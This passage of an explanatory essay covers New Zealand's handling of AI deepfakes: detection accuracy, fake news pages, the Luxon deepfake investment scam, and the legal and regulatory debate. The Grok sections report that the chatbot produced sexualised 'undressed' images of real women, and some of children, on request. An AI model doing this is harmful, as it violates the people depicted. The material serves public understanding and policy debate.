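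A watermark gives stronger evidence. Google's tools embed one called SynthID in the pixels of the images they make, and fact-checkers used a Google image search to find it in many of these pictures. But RNZ pointed out that readers have to know how to look for it, and few people scrolling through Facebook will. A missing watermark doesn't prove that an image is real, since a forger can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

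Lensen expects detection software to lose an "arms race" against the generators. Developers train AI models to produce the most realistic content possible, he told RNZ, so every improvement makes detection harder. Many generators are even trained to fool a detector. This is truer of an older type, generative adversarial networks, than of most current ones, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also opposes using detectors on student work, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

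Recent tests mostly support him. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on new AI videos of people speaking in public, using a scale where 100 percent means perfect separation of fake from real and 50 percent means guessing. The detector that did best on an older set of deepfakes fell from 94.3 percent on that set to 49.8 percent on the new videos, where the best score by any detector was 69.7 percent. All nine were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, so newer training data might help. Sharing also makes fakes harder to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated how a video changes as it spreads on social media, and the share of fakes caught by one group of detectors dropped from 46 percent to 1.4 percent.

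Detectors still have some use against simple fakes. Many of the tools tested for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* quickly identified a basic ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as AI-generated. But the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact says in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that it has not found such tools reliable and doesn't routinely use them.

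### How well people do

Lensen's June 2025 statement to RNZ that for the general public, "reliably recognising AI images is no longer possible" was too strong at the time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged portraits correctly 85.2 percent of the time, and some of the portraits were made with models available the month after he spoke. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people were right only 54 percent of the time, but he had deliberately picked difficult images.

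For video, Lensen's view now looks much closer to the truth. When Shykula and colleagues showed people silent five-second clips, the viewers correctly identified 52.6 percent of the AI-generated ones and 76 percent of the real ones. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result a bit. Viewers called a clip fake about twice as often when it was fake as when it was real, so they did better than guessing. Liang and colleagues got similar results with crisis videos. Their reviewers spotted 52.9 percent of clips from commercial generators, but only 40.7 percent of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest one to detect.

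These error rates also help explain the reaction to the landslide. Suppose one video in ten on somebody's feed is fake, and they judge as well as Shykula and colleagues' participants. Out of 100 videos, they would catch about five of the ten fakes and wrongly accuse about 22 of the 90 real ones, so roughly four in five of their accusations would be mistaken. People may be especially likely to make this mistake with natural scenes. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people, who were right 60 percent of the time overall and often mistook real environmental footage for AI. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), at least 70 percent of participants in each group said they choose AI when they can't decide.

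These participants all knew they were looking for fakes. Most people on Facebook aren't looking for them, so they would probably miss more, and may not realise it. FutureFive's *The 'AI confidence trap' many New Zealanders are caught in* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Avast in which 66 percent of New Zealand adults believed they would recognise an AI fake.

### When the source is fake too

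After the landslide, the online safety agency Netsafe advised people to look for "strange details", check the source, and ask who made an image and why. Lensen told people to go to authoritative sources, such as the National Emergency Management Agency, the local council and RNZ, and didn't suggest looking for strange details. His advice is better because people are bad at judging whether pictures are real.

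This advice is harder to follow when the source is an imitation. NZ News Hub's name resembled that of a broadcaster people remembered, and Lee found a fake image with what looked like a 1News logo. Civil defence officials in Gisborne warned of pages that used New Zealand phone numbers and addresses. Lensen says people should be suspicious of a "slightly weirdly named page" that nobody else refers to. In 2025 he had also suggested checking whether a profile has a history of legitimate posts on a common theme. NZ News Hub might have passed that test, because it posted about New Zealand news every day.

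The advice works much better if people ignore the logo and open the real outlet's website themselves. They also have to compare the pictures, because a reader who checked RNZ for the tourist boat that capsized near Akaroa would have found that the story was true and might have concluded that NZ News Hub's picture was real too. The advice doesn't help people who no longer believe the authoritative source. Viewers called the landslide clips fake even though the clips came from the BBC.

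Lensen therefore wants newsrooms to be very careful about using AI. He thinks AI slop may send people back to established outlets, but if those outlets use AI too, he asked, "where do we go for the truth?" Merja Myllylahti, a journalism researcher at Auckland University of Technology, would accept AI for research, transcription and summaries if newsrooms are open about it. Editors at TVNZ, RNZ, the *Herald* and Stuff told her they don't generate images or video with AI and would disclose it if they did. Under its principles, RNZ will "generally not" publish work created by generative AI, though according to The Spinoff, RNZ podcasts have used AI to reconstruct the voices of dead people. Lensen's warning makes most sense for pictures and voices, which audiences take as records, since a reporter who transcribes an interview with AI and checks the result does not create the same confusion.

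### Voice clones and the Luxon scam

Lensen's comments to reporters about fakes cover images, video and text but not voice clones, so the evidence on voice clones comes from other sources. RNZ's *Diabetes doctor caught in deepfake deception* (2025) describes a Facebook video that imitated the face and voice of Sir Jim Mann, a leading endocrinologist. It urged patients to stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug, and buy gummies instead. In early 2025 the government's National Cyber Security Centre described how a fraudster could clone an executive's voice to order a payment, but said such cases were not yet common in New Zealand. By November, 7 percent of respondents to a bank survey, reported in BNZ's *AI scam fears drive shift in New Zealanders’ online behaviour* (2025), had agreed on safe words with family and friends as a precaution.

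The best-documented financial harm began in July 2024, when Jill Creasy, a 72-year-old from Taranaki, saw a Facebook video advertisement in which Christopher Luxon, then prime minister, seemed to urge pensioners to buy Bitcoin. Nichols (2024) reports in *Pensioner loses $224k after being tricked by AI deepfake* that she responded, and a man posing as an investment adviser persuaded her to install software that gave him control of her computer. Over 26 days he made about a dozen payments from her accounts, most of them for $20,000, her daily limit. The money included an inheritance from her mother.

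Creasy called Luxon's apparent endorsement "the fishhook". The deepfake got her attention, but the rest was ordinary fraud, with a friendly voice on the phone and a false promise of 8.5 percent returns. The FMA, the country's financial regulator, published *Deepfake video scam warning* (2024) after a surge in complaints about similar advertisements, many of which led to copies of real news sites.

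Her bank, TSB, refused to refund her because she had installed the software and shared her security codes. In the November 2025 interview with The Spinoff, Lensen asked whether AI content should carry labels and whether banks are responsible when someone uses a deepfake to defraud a customer, but he didn't answer either question. He complained that almost no New Zealand law deals specifically with AI, so judges have to apply older laws "in the margins".

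He had been more definite about labels in June, when he told RNZ that a legal requirement to label all AI content was not very workable. He said that other countries would not adopt it, so bad actors could operate from abroad, and that nobody could police it. The disclosure rule he later proposed with Geddis covers only election advertisements. A general labelling law would not have protected Creasy, because the scammers who stole the $224,000 would not have labelled their videos.

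Bank liability is more promising, because a bank can see that a 72-year-old is suddenly sending $20,000 a day to a cryptocurrency exchange. TSB did contact Creasy, but she confirmed the payments and said the money was for a "family matter". When the fraudsters came back for more that October, she recorded them. *Scammers who used deepfake Luxon video to steal $224,000 caught on recording* (Nichols, 2024) describes one of them pretending to be a TSB employee and rehearsing her answers with her. Making banks liable would therefore help most if it led them to delay large unusual payments, because a scammer can coach a customer through any question the bank asks.

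## Sexualised deepfakes and the duties of platforms

During 2025, users of Elon Musk's social media platform X found that its chatbot, Grok, would "undress" a woman in a photo, redrawing her in underwear, a swimsuit or a suggestive pose. By early January 2026 users were making hundreds, perhaps thousands, of these requests an hour, according to RNZ's *The X Factor* (2026), and some had made sexualised images of children. Mudgway (2026), in *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes*, put the total at potentially three million sexualised images.

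X at first limited the feature to paying subscribers, but reporters found that the separate Grok app still made the pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. X then told the British government it would comply with British law. Musk said Grok would obey the law of each country and he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. In New Zealand, Luxon's office called this use of Grok "concerning" and said it was monitoring developments.

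The following week Mudgway and Lensen, in *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come*, criticised the New Zealand government for its silence. That was slightly unfair after the statement from Luxon's office, but the government had not proposed to do anything about Grok.

### Why they blame the company

Mudgway and Lensen argue the harm was easy to foresee, because Grok's undressing of women had been in the news for months. They say the tool removed the technical barrier to making a deepfake. Punishing a user comes too late for the victim and does nothing about the company that designed and released the tool. They ask "why not deepfakes of women?", since platforms already have to take down child sexual abuse material.

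Their case is stronger than the comparison suggests. A platform that takes down abuse material is usually removing something a stranger uploaded, but X's own software generated the Grok images. Brent Carey, the chief executive of Netsafe, made this point in RNZ's *'We can't rely on goodwill'* (2026), saying it was inadequate to blame only the users. X also cannot easily claim that it did not expect sexual images, since it sold a "Spicy Mode" that, according to the Classification Office, let subscribers make partially nude ones.

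The technical barrier to making sexualised deepfakes was already low without Grok. The first New Zealander convicted over them made his in 2024 with other apps, altering hundreds of photos of one victim. Grok mainly made undressing tools easier to find. As the Auckland journalist Russell Brown told RNZ, it turned something people had regarded as marginal into "a front and centre service".

### Women who stay out of public debate

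Mudgway and Lensen also describe a harm to women who never appear in a sexualised deepfake. If anyone can make a convincing sexual image of any woman, women have a reason to post less, and politicians and other public figures may leave public debate altogether. Mudgway and Lensen cite no cases or surveys to show this happening.

Some victims have changed their behaviour. The sports broadcaster Tiffany Salmond said in RNZ's *How would a move to criminalise pornographic deepfakes in New Zealand work?* (2025) that she now second-guesses which photos she shares, in case people think she is "inviting it". Summer Murphy, a victim in the 2024 case, told the court that she no longer posts online. But both women had already been targeted, so their experience doesn't show how women react to the threat alone. Salmond also publicly shamed the people who made the videos, so the abuse did not entirely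 silence her.

Sexualised deepfakes have targeted many politicians overseas. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Female politicians hurt by sexualized deepfakes*, name Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, among the targets, and say the trend is discouraging women from political life.

There is much less evidence from New Zealand. Te Pāti Māori described the fake images of its MPs to 1News as anti-Māori, not sexual. ACT MP Laura McClure held up a fake nude of herself in Parliament, but she had made it herself to argue for a new law. No New Zealand MP or candidate seems to have said publicly that sexualised deepfakes made them withdraw from politics or speak less, but people who decide not to stand rarely announce it. The office of the Privacy Commissioner (2026) also warned in a submission to MPs that deepfakes may deter people from taking part in democracy,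 though it gave no examples.

### Two pictures and the existing law

Someone can make a sexualised deepfake of a woman by copying a beach photo from her Instagram account and using an app to remove her swimsuit. They can also make one without uploading a photo, by typing a description into an image generator that produces a nude picture resembling her. The second method mostly threatens well-known women, including politicians, because a generator can rarely draw a recognisable private person from words alone.

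The main law is New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015*. Under its general offence, a prosecutor must prove that the man posted the picture intending to cause harm, which the Act defines as "serious emotional distress", and that he did cause it. Mudgway and Lensen object that this test focuses on the victim's reaction instead of the man's actions. They don't mention the need to prove intent, which has been the bigger obstacle in practice. The offence doesn't apply if he never posts the pictures. It can cover both if he posts them to hurt her, but he can say he was joking.

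The 2024 case depended heavily on luck. *NZ makes first deepfake porn prosecution* (Higgins, 2025) describes how the victim's father, who works in IT, built a fake website and sent the unknown offender a link. The man entered his mobile number to get a password, and the victim recognised it as belonging to someone from her old school. When she phoned him, he admitted that he had shared the pictures because she had rejected him. *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026) reports that police could prosecute only because of that confession. In May 2026 a judge sentenced the man to 24 months' intensive supervision. Netsafe had received hundreds of complaints about sexualised deepfakes in 2025 alone. The specialised police Lensen called for in 2023 might have done the investigating that fell to the father, but they would still have had to prove intent.

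New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications (Unauthorised Posting of Intimate Visual Recording) Amendment Act 2022* made "revenge porn" easier to prosecute. It made it an offence to post an intimate recording while knowing that the person had not consented, or being reckless about it, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove distress or an intention to cause it. But the main definition covers a recording of somebody undressed in a place where they could expect privacy. The beach photo and the generated picture both seem to fall outside it, because the woman in the photo was in public and wearing a swimsuit, and the generated picture isn't a recording of anybody.

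Most victims want the picture taken down before anything else, and the Act is weak here too. As the Privacy Commissioner's office explained, a website avoids liability if it passes a complaint to the person who posted the picture and removes the picture within 48 hours if he doesn't respond. If he does respond, the site can leave it up and keep its legal protection, so an abuser may be able to keep a picture online by replying.

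Mudgway and Lensen suggest using the Privacy Act 2020 for a complaint against X itself. The beach photo is personal information when the man uploads it, and the altered version probably is too. The generated picture could also count if people can identify the woman, because the Act covers false information. Whether the picture was altered or generated therefore matters less under this Act, but the remedies are poor. Mudgway and Lensen say that investigations can take years and usually bring little compensation, with responsibility split between the user, the platform and the AI developer. The Privacy Commissioner's office largely agreed, telling MPs that the Act includes no right to have information erased and no civil fines. The Act also favours conciliation, which could mean asking a victim to negotiate with her abuser.

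The third route is Tech New Zealand's voluntary industry code, the *Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice for Online Safety and Harms* (2022), whose founding signatories include Meta, Google, TikTok and Twitter (now X). It covers harassment, which could include either picture. But Mudgway and Lensen say it sets no standards for generative AI and doesn't require companies to assess risks before releasing an AI tool, so X could let Grok make deepfakes and still comply. The code has a public complaints process and a section on redress, but a company that dislikes the outcome can presumably leave the code.

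The law is much stricter when the picture shows a child. In *There is no AI loophole* (2026), Chief Censor Caroline Flora explained that New Zealand can ban a sexual image of a child as "objectionable" whether it is an altered photo or entirely generated, and even if no such child exists. Making, possessing or sharing it can bring serious criminal penalties. But her office can't ban the tool that made the image, and Flora also said that censorship law doesn't assess the personal violation when somebody fakes an intimate image of an adult.

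### Laura McClure's bill

McClure's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2025) would deal with both pictures of the adult woman. It would extend the definition of an intimate visual recording to include one "created, synthesised, or altered" without the person's knowledge or consent, if the person appears to be naked, in underwear, having sex, or doing something private such as showering. Prosecutors could then use the easier 2022 offence. The bill would also amend the Crimes Act so that making such a picture could be an offence even if nobody posts it, punishable by up to three years in prison.

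The bill's wording still needs work. In *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), the New Zealand Law Society asks how a court should decide whether a picture "appears to" show a particular woman if her classmates think it does but her close friends don't. This would matter most for generated pictures, which have no original photo to compare them with. The Law Society also worries that the bill could criminalise satire, such as a video that shows a politician in long woolly underpants because he wants to cut pensioners' heating payments. It suggests a defence for material that is solely satire or political comment.

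All parties supported the bill at its first reading on 20 May 2026. It then went to a select committee, whose report was due on 19 November, after the election. In September, MacManus (2026) wrote in *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations* that the bill could not become law before the next parliamentary term.

Even if the bill passes, it will place no duty on companies to make their tools safer. ACT presented this as an advantage, quoting McClure's description of the bill as a "simple tweak to existing laws" that would not create a new regulatory regime. By July, however, McClure was encouraging MPs to consider a wider revamp of the law and possible regulation of AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026). Lensen had also called the bill a good first step in November 2025.

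The government has done little about the tools since January. That month the education minister, Erica Stanford, said the country would need an online regulator and a law to protect children. In August the government introduced a bill to keep under-16s off social media, but its partners ACT and New Zealand First withdrew their support. An age limit would not help adult victims anyway. MacManus reports that officials had drawn up plans in 2023 for a regulator that could fine platforms, but that the ACT minister Brooke van Velden scrapped them.

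### What a platform duty would involve

Mudgway and Lensen want the law to make companies assess the risks of their AI tools, build effective guardrails and prevent predictable misuse. Under such a law, X would have had to consider what people might do with Grok's ability to edit photos of strangers before releasing it. X could then have made Grok refuse to undress real people, and tested whether users could get around the refusal by asking for a bikini. The article doesn't say who would enforce these duties, how large the penalties would be, or how likely misuse must be to count as predictable.

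In May, Mudgway went further on her own, calling for a ban on "nudify" apps and stronger obligations for app stores. She cited an investigation that found dozens of nudify and face-swap apps in Apple's and Google's stores, often disguised as photo editors. The app store proposal is practical because New Zealand could deal with two large companies much more easily than with dozens of obscure developers.

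McClure argued in January that hundreds of platforms offer this technology, so going after X would be "whack-a-mole" and the law should target abusers directly. This is a good argument against blocking X, but Mudgway and Lensen didn't propose that. The number of platforms is a reason to apply the duty to all of them, although it also makes enforcement harder. New Zealand would still need McClure's bill to deal with people who run downloaded image generators on their own computers, because no platform duty can stop them.

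Free speech is the other main argument for lighter regulation. PILLAR NZ's *Australia's Digital Crackdown Is a Warning for New Zealand* (2026) points out that if leaving a post online could cost a company billions and deleting a lawful one costs almost nothing, the company will delete too much. This is a serious problem for rules about what people may post, but a much smaller one for rules about what an image generator will draw, because someone who cannot use Grok to undress a stranger can still say whatever they like about her. Some satire would suffer, such as the woolly underpants cartoon, but the satirist could draw it another way.

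It is less clear that New Zealand could make a foreign company obey. Mudgway and Lensen treat Musk's retreat in Britain as proof that political will and strong regulation work. They also expected the change to apply only to British users, which is a good reason for New Zealand to have its own law. But Britain is a far bigger market, and a 2024 survey found that 73 percent of New Zealanders never used X. A company could decide that complying with unusual New Zealand rules wasn't worth the trouble.

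### The record overseas

Australia provides the most useful evidence. In 2024 it made sharing sexualised deepfakes a crime punishable by up to six years in prison, or seven if the person also made them. Its online safety regulator says several commonly used nudify apps have since become unavailable there, according to MacManus. Foreign developers evidently respond to a medium-sized country, but this doesn't show that fewer women became victims, since users may have moved to other apps. Australia's social media ban for under-16s gives reason for caution. Platforms removed nearly five million accounts within a week, but the regulator later found more than 80 percent of underage teenagers still using the apps.

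Other countries have mostly started with criminal law. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, reports that South Korea can imprison people for up to seven years for making a sexualised deepfake and up to three for watching one. England and Wales have made it an offence to create one without consent. In April the British MP Vaz (2026) welcomed an amendment that would also criminalise making or supplying nudification tools. But Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that a minister had pushed back against a proposal in the House of Lords to make providers assess their services for risk in advance and report what they found to Ofcom within 48 hours.

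Lensen had this kind of gap in mind when he said in August 2026 that New Zealand "continues to fall behind on regulation". In The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026), he said the country's trading partners all had some form of AI regulation, and that without it New Zealand would look "like someone you don't want to trade with". MacManus's comparison with Australia supports the claim that New Zealand is falling behind, at least for online safety. Lensen gave no example of lost trade, and the government was then using its light-touch approach to court companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

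His practical advice was better. He suggested that New Zealand align its rules with those of Australia or the European Union, and so "copy their homework", because large companies would then find it easier to comply. This deals with much of the problem of being a small market. It also fits the government's stated wish to be a "fast follower", which can be sensible if ministers eventually adopt such rules. Lensen would still adapt the rules to local needs, including obligations to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi. He also called for New Zealand to set up an Office of AI like the one Australia had announced in July, and thought it would be cheap and an "obvious" place to start.

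On 26 November Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media and allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. It is the closest measure yet to what Mudgway and Lensen asked for, but it is too new to have results. According to PILLAR NZ, which opposes the law, both National and Labour have said they want to follow Australia's model. ACT might object, since it said in January that regulating the companies or the technology would go too far.
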